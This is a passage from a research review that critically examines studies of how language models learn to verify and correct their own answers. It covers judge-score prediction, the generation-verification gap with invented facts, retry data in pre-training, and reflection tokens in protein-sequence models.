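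Some separation is unavoidable, however, because a model that is about to write "wait" must have a hidden state that makes "wait" a likely next word. The groups also differ in whether a marker follows, not in whether the solution contains an error. The map could therefore reflect which word the model is about to write rather than any ability to judge.

Changing the hidden states gave stronger evidence. The researchers subtracted the average state without a marker from the average state with one, then shifted the model's hidden states in the direction of the difference as it worked. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the competition problems from 44.8% to 56.8%. Adding "wait" to the text raised it only to 46.0% and produced longer solutions, so length alone cannot explain the larger gain. On graduate-level science questions, shifting the hidden states lowered accuracy from 16.2% to 14.8%.

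The base model therefore contained something that could improve its mathematics without further training. But the experiment measured problem-solving, and the direction may make the model work more carefully in general. The origin of this ability is also unknown, because Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's training data.

### Predicting a judge's scores

Base models might also be able to judge work that has no single right answer. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-4B-Base with a few worked examples and asked it to answer open-ended requests, then predict how another model, GPT-5.4, would score each answer. The five scores, each from 0 to 9, covered helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

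The researchers measured how close the predictions were with a quantity they call calibration:

calibration = (1 − average error / 9)²

The average error is the mean distance between predicted and actual scores across the five qualities. Perfect predictions get 1, and predictions that are off by 2 points on average get about 0.60. The base model scored between 0.50 and 0.70, so its predictions were off by roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points. The researchers concluded that the ability was largely present before any targeted training and only needed to be brought out.

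Their method for doing so, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), alternates between two phases:

1. In the RL phase, the model writes answers with predicted scores, and GPT-5.4 scores the answers. The reward is 70% answer quality and 30% calibration. Quality is the average of the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A reply with missing or unreadable predictions gets −1.
2. In the fine-tuning phase, the researchers take the model's answers from the first phase and replace its predictions with the judge's actual scores. The model trains to predict only those score tokens. The selection deliberately includes low and high scores, because a model that saw mostly middling ones would learn to predict the middle.

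The model went through this cycle 15 times with the same 160 prompts. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Base, from Meta.

| Calibration | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.731 | 0.501 | 0.749 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.580 | 0.682 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.609 | 0.380 | 0.511 |
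| WildBench 2 | 0.504 | 0.609 | 0.369 | 0.531 |

SEE also did better than the RL phase alone, which reached 0.675 for Qwen on HelpSteer2 after training on about 5,000 prompts. SEE still had the highest calibration on every benchmark when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rescored the answers, so the models had learned something more general than GPT-5.4's preferences.

The training was more extensive than the figure of 160 examples suggests. The model wrote eight answers each time it saw a prompt, so 15 passes through 160 prompts produced 19,200 answers for GPT-5.4 to score. With that much feedback, some of the improvement may be new learning rather than the drawing out of an ability the model already had.

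The two phases were also less separate than the design suggests, because training only on the scores still changed the weights the model uses to write its answers. When the researchers removed the RL updates and trained Qwen only on the score tokens, calibration on Arena-Hard still rose to 0.606, nearly as high as with the full method, but answer quality fell from 0.568 to 0.472.

### What a constant guess would score

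The claim that base models can already judge depends on their results before further training. These results are hard to interpret without knowing how well a model could do by giving every answer the same scores. Zhang and colleagues compare the base model with random guessing, but not with this baseline.

Suppose the judge used each score from 0 to 9 equally often. A model that always predicted 5 would be off by 2.5 points on average, and its calibration would be at least 0.52. That is higher than Qwen's 0.517 on Arena-Hard and 0.504 on WildBench. Under the same assumption, a random guess would score about 0.41, and Llama scored lower than that on both benchmarks. The judge's real scores were not spread evenly, but always predicting 5 would probably be more accurate on them, because GPT-5.4's scores for the helpfulness, correctness and coherence of Qwen's answers averaged about 5 on those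 two benchmarks.

In the paper's two printed examples, the base model predicted the same five scores for both of its answers. In one, it wrongly called the AK-47 a bullpup, a rifle with the magazine behind the trigger. In the other, it answered a question about a crash in Anki, a flashcard program, with advice better suited to a web browser.

| | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Calibration |
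|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's prediction, both answers | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.39 and 0.47 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.54 and 0.51 |
| Judge on the AK-47 answer | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | |
| Judge on the Anki answer | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | |

The researchers chose these cases to show the base model failing, so they are not typical. Still, the model gave both a false answer and poor advice 8 for correctness, so it did not distinguish good answers from bad ones. It may have copied a common pattern of scores from the examples in its prompt.

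A second measure has the same weakness. On HelpSteer2, the base model's five most probable digits included the judge's score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five random digits. But if the judge gave mostly high scores, a model that ranked the high digits first for every answer would also beat 50%. A better test would measure whether the model's predictions rise and fall with the judge's scores across answers.

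The evidence that SEE can teach a model to predict a judge's scores is stronger than the evidence that the base model could already do so. After training, the predictions were about as accurate for very low and very high scores as for middling ones, which would not be possible if the model always guessed the same score.

Both claims have other limits. The researchers trained each model once per condition, so the variation between runs is unknown. They counted only replies with readable scores. All the judges were language models, so the results show agreement with models and not necessarily with people.

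### Why dates do not identify documents

Of these studies, Essential AI's gives the clearest evidence of when this ability appears. One of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints produced an objection to a wrong answer after 38 billion tokens, about 1% of its pre-training, so instruction data, reasoning traces and reward cannot have been necessary for that. The Qwen studies show only that some of this ability was present before post-training. As Kou and colleagues point out, Qwen3's pre-training included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data, and it is unclear whether this contained reasoning traces. Qwen3-4B-Base might therefore have been trained on many examples of models scoring answers. Llama 3 came out before HelpSteer2, so it cannot have been trained on that dataset, but its training data could have included other ratings.

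OLMo 2's training data is documented, but we can't use it to identify which documents mattered either. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), all three sizes trained on the same first-stage mix. The 7-billion-parameter model went through it once, the 13-billion one 1.2 times and the 32-billion one 1.5 times. Because the mix stayed the same, a checkpoint trained on twice as many tokens had trained on about twice as much of everything, including forum arguments, code, proofs and encyclopedia articles. Across checkpoints, the ability to recover from errors would therefore correlate equally with the amount of each.

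Separating these sources would require changing the training data, for example by retraining OLMo 2 without pages in which people correct one another. Shah and colleagues were surprised to find so much reflection in models trained on web text, and left it to future work to identify the data responsible.

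## Why models recognise correct facts before they can state them

Facts are easier to trace to training data than the ability to spot mistakes is. A researcher can invent a fact and write every sentence that mentions it, and so know exactly what a model has read about it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) used this method to study the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. It found that models could confirm a new fact before they could state it.

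Davidson and colleagues separate this factual gap from two others. The factual gap resembles the difference between recognising a name and recalling it, as when someone cannot name the capital of Australia but agrees that it is Canberra. A computational gap arises when checking takes less work than solving. Checking a finished sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits, while filling one in can take a long search. Whether a clever method could always avoid such a search is the P versus NP question in computer science. An aesthetic gap is the ability to recognise good writing without being able to produce it. In creative work, the check is only an approximate judgement of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that picking the outputs that score best therefore raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any particular one is good.

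Facts are the easiest of these to study because they have definite answers and a researcher can link each one to particular sentences. All three gaps are between two abilities within one model. Whether training a model to solve problems also teaches it to check solutions is a separate question.

### Correcting for guesses

Davidson and colleagues score the two abilities as follows:

U_G = the average probability that the model gives the right answer

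U_V = (1 − α) × (share of true statements accepted) + α × (share of false statements rejected)

U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

Here α is the proportion of false statements among those the model checks. The last formula subtracts the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict.

Suppose a model can state only 10% of a set of facts, but accepts 90% of true statements about them and rejects 70% of false ones. If half the statements are false, U_V is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80, which is 0.30 above chance. If only one statement in ten is false, U_V rises to 0.88, but calling everything true would score 0.90, so U′_V is −0.02. The model could therefore help settle a dispute between two people but be useless for finding the occasional error in a reliable text.

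The scores of 0.10 and 0.80 are not directly comparable, because guessing gives the right verdict half the time but almost never the right name. A model that recognised only the facts it could state and guessed about the rest would score 0.10 + 0.90/2 = 0.55 on verdicts. The other 0.25 of the 0.80 score must come from facts that the model recognises but cannot state.

### Teaching models 150 invented facts

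The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned eight models on these 1,500 sentences, one smaller (3 to 4 billion parameters) and one larger (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

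After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to judge a false claim about it. The training text contained only statements, so the models were never trained on these test formats during the experiment. For each verification question, the researchers asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to allow for models that tend to agree with whatever they are asked.

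All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. The larger models learned faster, and with enough training most models could state the facts as well as they could verify them. The exception was the smaller Phi-4 model, which was still better at verifying them when training ended. Training loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily while this gap between verifying and stating opened and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed it.

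A likely reason is that the model chooses between only two words when it judges a statement, but has to pick the right tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more when it names a drug. A weak association between Hoibalbali and the disease might be enough for the model to answer "true", but not enough to make Hoibalbali its most probable answer when it has to name the drug.

But the false statements may have been too easy to reject. According to the paper's appendix, these statements paired an invented drug with a real disease such as malaria, because the researchers thought a claim about two unrelated invented names would have no definite answer. A model that had only learned to accept any pair of invented names would therefore have scored as if it had learned the facts. Swapping the cures of two invented diseases would have been a harder test.

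The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern with real facts. After a model was fine-tuned on one specialised domain, its accuracy on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer, fell from 65.03% to 43.95%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests covered different facts from TriviaQA, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

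In the last phase, the researchers rewrote all the sentences about a fact to give a new answer and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. None of the new sentences said that the old answer was wrong. Real text often omits this too, since a report of a change may not spell out which earlier statements no longer hold. A judge trained on such text could accept an outdated answer as correct. Explicit retractions in the training data might prevent this, but the study did not test them.

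### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models were trained on, so they compared facts about events from 2002 to 2024 that probably receive different amounts of coverage.

| Fact | Expected coverage | Sample per year | How they made a false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing value of the S&P 500, a US share index | High | 100 days | Changed the value by up to 2% |
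| Final score of an NBA basketball game | Medium | 50 games | Changed the score by 1 to 10 points |
| Winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery | Low | 40 draws | Changed two of the five main numbers |

In tests of three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, the models could neither state nor verify the oldest and most obscure facts. They could verify facts with more coverage in the training data more reliably than they could state them, and with still more coverage they could do both. They reached this last stage for earlier years with share prices than with basketball scores, and never fully reached it with lottery numbers. The fine-tuning experiment showed the same order, although here the amount of coverage was assumed, not measured. The false versions here also closely resembled the true ones, so a model could not reject them just because the names did not belong together.

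The clearest gap is in basketball. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its verdicts were therefore 84% accurate, compared with the 75% expected from recalling half the scores and guessing the rest. If two people disagree about the score of one of these games and one of them is right, asking the model for the score is no better than tossing a coin. If the model instead checks both claims, and its verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

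The averages over all three subjects are less convincing. The third column below shows the verdict accuracy each model would reach if it recognised only the facts it could state and guessed the rest.

| Model | Facts it could state | Expected verdict accuracy | Actual verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 72.5% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 65% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82.5% | 83% |
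| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 81% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 68% | 67% |

The expected and actual figures are almost the same. Davidson and colleagues report gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points for these models at low reasoning effort, the setting for all the figures in the table, but they subtract the second column from the fourth without correcting for guesses. Their finding that smaller models have wider gaps has the same problem. The widest gap at that setting, 39 points, belongs to GPT-5.4 nano, which stated none of the facts and gave the right verdict 39% of the time. That is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so guesses in this test may be right less than half the time. If so, the other models' averages do include some recognition beyond recall.

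The check on updated facts has a different weakness. It used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. Models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than they were to reject a random song from the top ten. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a remnant of the multi-verse state. However, a new chart doesn't make the previous week's chart false, so these facts were not updated, and the models may have confused neighbouring dates.

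In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each in both directions. If an article says that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks where Oasis first played, and the reverse question asks which band first played there. Nearly all the models found reverse questions harder when they had to produce the answer. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly, and 74% when asked in reverse. But with multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Guessing cannot explain why the extra difficulty disappeared, because the chance of guessing correctly is the same in both directions. Recognition therefore seems to depend less than recall on the order in which the training text presented the fact.

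The two studies seem to disagree about whether thinking helps models state facts. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort from low to medium made no difference. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not state directly. This second study compared thinking with no thinking, so the first few steps may bring most of the benefit. Its facts also came with names and places that could prompt a memory, unlike a lottery draw.

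### When models filter their own answers

An earlier study measured the gap without anyone supplying statements to check. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had base models write 128 answers to each question and then judge each answer. They kept the answers that the model rated highly and measured the improvement:

gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers

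relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy of all the answers), averaged over the questions

If 60% of the answers to a question are right and filtering raises that to 70% of the answers kept, the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap is 25%, because 10 points is a quarter of the 40 points between 60% and 100%.

With some ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. The following results are for Qwen-1.5 models that scored their own answers on a scale of 1 to 10 for grade-school mathematics problems.

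| Parameters | Accuracy of all answers | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.31% | −0.01 points | −0.13% |
| 4 billion | 50.21% | 2.14 points | 6.92% |
| 72 billion | 74.55% | 2.47 points | 14.96% |

The gain from filtering hardly changed between the 4-billion and 72-billion models, but it rose as a share of errors because the larger model made fewer of them. The trend is therefore weaker evidence of improved checking than it first seems. Like the trend across OLMo 2's checkpoints, it is not evidence that any particular kind of data caused it. When Song and colleagues repeated the test on three families of chat models, two did not show the trend.

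On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap nearly vanished. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model answered 41.45% correctly, and filtering added at most 0.28 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. Davidson and colleagues propose that these models had seen the facts often enough to learn both to recognise and to state them. That seems unlikely for the large share of questions that the models got wrong.

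The way Song and colleagues measured the gap could also explain the result, because filtering helps only if the model wrote the right answer at least once. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models, and added the right answer when it was missing. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Filtering the model's own answers would miss these cases.

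In sudoku, only the largest models gained from checking their own answers, even though a four-by-four puzzle is easy to check and the prompt stated the rules. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's score from 8.82% to about 26%, but the 7-billion-parameter model did not improve. Yet many smaller models could usefully check their own mathematics. Song and colleagues suspected that pre-training had included examples of people checking mathematics but not sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

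A later paper, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, also found that models gained more from checking in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend on knowledge. But newer reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers, so the gains did not keep growing with compute. This may be because these models already check as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

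### Knowing a fact and knowing how to judge

The main limitation of the invented-facts experiment is that its models had already learned to follow instructions, so they could answer questions such as "Is this answer correct?" before they were trained on facts about Hoibalbali. Davidson and colleagues chose such models so that trouble with the question format would not be mistaken for ignorance of the fact. The experiment therefore shows what supplies the knowledge behind a verdict, but not how models learn to judge. The researchers also added the facts after pre-training, in short, repetitive sentences, so the timing might differ for facts learned from ordinary web text.

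Other evidence suggests that knowledge and skill can come from different data. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compares two models that learned the same new facts about capitals from plain statements. One had previously trained only on statements, while the other had practised five forms of request. Both completed the original kind of statement over 99% of the time. When the request was in list form, the first model retrieved almost none of the facts, while the second did about as well as before. The test measured retrieval, not judging, but a verdict also answers a particular form of request, and a model may need practice with that form too.

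Gekhman and colleagues found a similar separation inside finished models. They trained a classifier on about 2,000 questions with labelled answers, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the models' own true-or-false verdicts did. The models had stored information that would have improved their verdicts, but their training had not taught them to use it fully.

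## Adding examples of checking and correction to pre-training text

The most direct way to find out which text teaches a model to check its work is to change the training text. One obvious change is to add examples of someone making a mistake and correcting it right away. Published writing contains few of these because authors usually delete the mistakes they notice. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on retry data, which is text where a correction immediately follows a wrong step, and compared them with models trained on error-free text.

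A program wrote all the training text, so the researchers knew where every error was. Each word problem describes quantities, some of which depend on others, and the solution has to compute each quantity after the ones it depends on. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. The sum is 7 rather than 30 because the arithmetic in these problems starts again from 0 after 22. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity too early, such as the total number of backpacks at Central High before the number of film studios is known.

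To make retry data, the program sometimes inserted a false start before a step in a correct solution. A false start is the name of a quantity that cannot be computed yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back". The retry rate is the probability of an insertion. At a rate of 0.5, half of the steps have at least one false start and a quarter have at least two. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with a higher retry rate trained on fewer problems.

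| Retry rate | 23-operation problems | 32-operation problems | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 0.4 | 90.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| 0.5, false starts masked | 94.8% | 96.2% | 97.7% |

The models in the first column of results had trained on problems with at most 15 operations, and those in the second on problems with at most 21, so both tests were harder than anything in training. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. Masking, in the last row, means the model reads the false starts but does not train to predict them.

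Each figure is the best of four results (two training runs, each with two ways of generating answers), so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall effect is large. On the 23-operation problems, the share of wrong solutions fell from 22.3% with error-free text to 6.4% at a retry rate of 0.5.

### Why mistakes in the data did not cause more mistakes

Models trained on text full of false starts do not necessarily produce many of their own. Those trained at a retry rate of 0.2 went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. This is probably because there are many possible mistakes and each one is rare. Suppose a solution has two valid next steps and eight premature ones. At a retry rate of 0.5, each valid step comes next 25% of the time and each premature one only 6.25%, so a model that picks the most probable continuation will still choose a valid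 step. Models trained at that rate did go back two to four times per problem. Masking reduced this but made little difference to accuracy.

It is less clear how the retry data helped. The models may have learned to correct themselves. If about half of their 0.3 retractions per problem repaired a real mistake, that would be enough to explain a gain of 14 percentage points. But each false start in the data is also a labelled example of a step that does not work, which might help a model choose the right step the first time. That would be better problem-solving rather than self-correction. Ye and colleagues counted the retractions but not how many were necessary.

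### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Models trained only on correct solutions already had some information about their mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained a small add-on to read a model's internal state just after it named a quantity and predict whether that quantity was ready to compute. The predictions were 99% accurate across all possible quantities, but only about 60% accurate on the models' own mistakes. Those mistakes are a much harder test, because a model tends to choose a step too early when its internal state wrongly represents that step as ready.

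The researchers then had the model discard any sentence this detector flagged and write another, with up to ten retries per solution. Accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose from 78% to 80%, compared with 95% for the best model trained on retry data.

Poor detection explains only part of why the gain was so small. If the detector had caught 60% of the mistakes and every retry had succeeded, accuracy would have reached about 91%. But each retry is another random sample from the model that made the mistake, and the detector can miss any new mistake it makes. Ye and colleagues suggest that real correction requires the model to revise the internal computation that led to the error, which is a different skill from noticing the error.

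The paper's own comparison limits this conclusion. The same method of discarding and rewriting worked much better with a perfect detector than with the trained one, so detection was still part of the problem. A detector that is 99% accurate on ordinary steps can be poor at finding the mistakes a model makes.

### Whether the skill can come later

Many developers start from an existing model, so it matters whether they can add this skill after pre-training. Ye and colleagues tried LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of adjustments to them. The rank of the adjustments determines the number of new parameters. The comparison used a retry rate of 0.2 and no masking.

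| Training | 23-operation problems | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free pre-training only | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Then LoRA on retry data, lowest rank | 63.3% | 85.2% |
| Then LoRA on retry data, highest rank | 78.8% | 91.8% |
| Then full fine-tuning on retry data | 88.3% | 96.9% |
| Retry data from the start | 91.6% | 96.2% |

At low rank, LoRA made the models worse, and at high rank it left their performance roughly unchanged. On the easier set of problems, LoRA used as many tokens as the original pre-training, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the failure. The researchers concluded that correction requires larger changes to the model than LoRA can make. However, they applied it only to the embeddings, which represent the individual tokens, and to two of the matrices in the attention mechanism, which draws information from earlier text. The rest of the network stayed frozen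 even at the highest rank. The failure could therefore be due to which weights they trained as well as how many.

A model can learn to correct itself late in training, provided that all its weights can change and it sees enough examples. In the paper's experiments, full fine-tuning worked about as well as starting with retry data, although it doubled the total amount of training. The paper recommends adding retry data during pre-training and strongly discourages fine-tuning for this purpose, which goes further than its results support.

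### From generated problems to real models

Steps known to be wrong are hard to get outside a generated dataset, so Ye and colleagues tried a simpler substitute. They took a step from later in the same solution and inserted it too early. This requires no understanding of the problem, but some of the inserted steps are valid because they are already possible at that point. At a retry rate of 0.1, the average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly higher than with real mistakes. At 0.5 it fell to 74.6%, compared with 91.8% for error-free text and 97.5% for real mistakes at the same rate. This may be because the models had learned to withdraw valid steps. If so, accurate labels matter most when correction data makes up a large share of the text.

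*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) applied the low-effort method to a real pre-trained model, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenCoder, to teach it to turn English questions into database queries. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for about 9,000 training questions, and the researchers replaced some steps with others from the same solution, followed by a go-back marker and the right step. Continued pre-training on this data raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over training on the same steps without errors. LoRA again failed. The researchers prepared 20 versions of the data, with different retry rates and ways of choosing the wrong step, so the best gain probably overstates the gain a developer should expect from any one version.

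Training a model on inserted errors also does not guarantee that it will correct its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on inserted errors and their corrections. A Qwen model then recognised 94% of inserted errors in sudoku puzzles, but only 8% of errors made by a copy of the same base model trained on clean solutions.

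### Teaching Llama to check before reinforcement learning

Retry data contains only a marker and a better step, with no explanation of what went wrong. Reasoning models usually write more than that. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model must already have habits such as checking and correction before RL can build on them. It used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

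The researchers gave two base models of similar size the same RL training, with a reward for correct answers. Both began with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60%, while Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30%. They used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' solutions: verifying a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting a subgoal and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama.

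The two models differ in many other ways, so that comparison alone cannot identify the cause. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed what the models had learned before RL. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to 1,200 games using only specified behaviours, and fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of them. One set contained all four behaviours, one contained only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one of the others. After this fine-tuning, which the researchers call priming, both models improved substantially during RL, and Llama matched or exceeded the original Qwen.

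Two control sets tested whether the form of the solutions could explain this. One left the space for reasoning empty, and the other filled it with meaningless placeholder text to match the length of the solutions with all four behaviours. Llama still reached only about 30% to 35% with either control, so longer answers alone did not help. The empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

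Another training set contained all four behaviours, but only in solutions that failed to reach the target. Llama did as well after training on this set as after training on correct solutions. This rules out correct answers as the source of the improvement, but the quality of the checking may still matter. An attempt that never reaches a target of 32 can include many correct checks, such as noticing that 40 is too high. Testing whether correct checks matter would require a set with false ones.

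All the successful sets included backtracking, so the experiment cannot show whether verification, the more important behaviour for a study of judging, would have worked by itself. The control sets also contained no arithmetic, so some of the benefit might have come from reading any coherent attempt at Countdown, with or without backtracking.

In models primed with all four behaviours, RL strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. Qwen also became less explicit about its checking late in training. Instead of writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", it increasingly tried one combination after another without commenting on the failures.

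### Rewriting mathematics from the web

Priming used examples of the same game that the models later played. To test whether more general text would work, Gandhi and colleagues turned to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They first had Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger relative of the small Qwen model, look for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and 200,000 from FineMath, a similar collection. Verification and backtracking were rare in both.

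The researchers then built two training sets:

1. Qwen-2.5-32B classified OpenWebMath documents by whether they contained each behaviour.
2. The researchers put documents with the behaviours into an enriched set and documents with little sign of them into a control set.
3. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer.
4. Llama-3.2-3B continued its pre-training on one of the two sets, each 8.3 million tokens long.
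5. Each version of Llama then had RL training on Countdown.

The version trained on the enriched set improved about as much as Qwen had and kept using the behaviours throughout RL. The control version improved little and behaved much like the original Llama. A tiny amount of text, compared with the trillions of tokens in ordinary pre-training, was enough to change what the model gained from RL. The control set contained real mathematical reasoning in the same format, so this result also partly answers the question that the empty controls left open.

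The rewriting makes it harder to say why the enriched set worked. The same model rewrote both sets, so neither the format nor the model's general style can explain the difference, but its instructions may have differed. The main text of the paper describes the rewriting as preserving the behaviours that were naturally present or absent, but according to the appendix, the model had explicit instructions to include the behaviours in the enriched set and no such instructions for the control. It could therefore have added checks and changes of approach that were not in the original text.

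If so, the experiment is still evidence that text with more checking and backtracking prepares a model better for RL. It is much weaker evidence that selecting the right web pages would be enough. Llama may have learned Qwen's way of reasoning from the rewritten text, which would help explain why it caught up with a Qwen model. An instruction to backtrack might also have produced reasoning that was more careful in other ways.

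The source documents are another possible confound. The classifier chose different pages for the two sets, and pages where people change their minds may also cover harder problems or explain them more fully. Training on two rewrites of the same documents, one made with the instruction and one without, would isolate the effect of the added behaviours. Training on the selected pages without rewriting them would measure the effect of the web text itself.

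Both parts of the study measured success at Countdown, where checking means doing a calculation and comparing the result with a target. The behaviour counts did not distinguish correct checks from false ones, and the study did not test the models' verdicts on other answers. Gandhi and colleagues therefore give good evidence that habits of checking and backtracking in the training text affect later problem-solving, but it is unknown whether the same text makes a model a better judge or critic.

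### A reflection token for proteins

The strongest claim that reflection has to come from pre-training concerns models that do not use human language. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A mass spectrometer breaks a peptide into fragments and measures them, and the model must infer the amino acid sequence from the measurements. Its normal vocabulary is the 20 amino acids, so it cannot write that it has made a mistake.

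The researchers added one token, meaning "reflect". During training, they put a wrong amino acid into some sequences, followed by the new token and the right amino acid. They chose some wrong amino acids at random and took others from later in the same sequence, which makes the error more plausible. They did not train the model to predict the wrong amino acids. The table gives simple averages over peptides from nine species.

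| Training | Correct amino acids | Correct whole peptides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-training | 71.4% | 52.1% |
| Then fine-tuning, random errors in 60% of sequences | 72.9% | 51.4% |
| Pre-training, random errors in 60% | 76.6% | 56.2% |
| Pre-training, both kinds of error in 60% | 78.0% | 58.7% |
| Pre-training, both kinds of error in 90% | 78.8% | 59.9% |

The models pre-trained with errors used the reflect token in the test, but the fine-tuned model never did. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reflection emerges only through pre-training.

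But the pre-trained models seldom used the token either. At the 90% error rate, it appeared in 4.5% of sequences, and only 12.7% of its uses corrected an error. In 67.8% of uses the model repeated its first choice, and in the other 19.5% it changed its answer without correcting it. If no sequence used the token more than once, corrections occurred in about 0.6% of sequences. The share of completely correct peptides rose by almost 8 percentage points, so visible self-correction can explain only a small part of the gain.

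The researchers also propose another cause for the improvement. The standard model began to overfit, memorising its training examples and becoming worse on new ones. The inserted errors changed each time a sequence came up, which made memorising harder. This could have improved the model even if the reflect token did nothing useful. Training with the inserted errors but without the token would have tested this.

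The model also had trouble making corrections when told where to make them. The researchers chose ten sequences with errors the model had missed and inserted the reflect token by hand at the right place. The model corrected two. This is a very small test, but the result is consistent with the difference between noticing and repairing errors in the arithmetic experiments.

The claim about pre-training does not transfer easily to language. According to the paper, fine-tuning fails because a model trained on English and then on proteins keeps its reasoning skills in English and cannot express them in amino acids. A model fine-tuned to correct English text does not have this barrier, because its vocabulary already includes words such as "wait" and "actually" and its training text contains examples of people using them. Evidence from language models also counts against the claim, since 1,000 fine-tuning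 examples were enough to prepare Llama for RL in the Countdown study. The peptide results are better evidence that a new symbol for correction can be hard to add late in training, and that training with inserted errors can raise accuracy for reasons other than self-correction.

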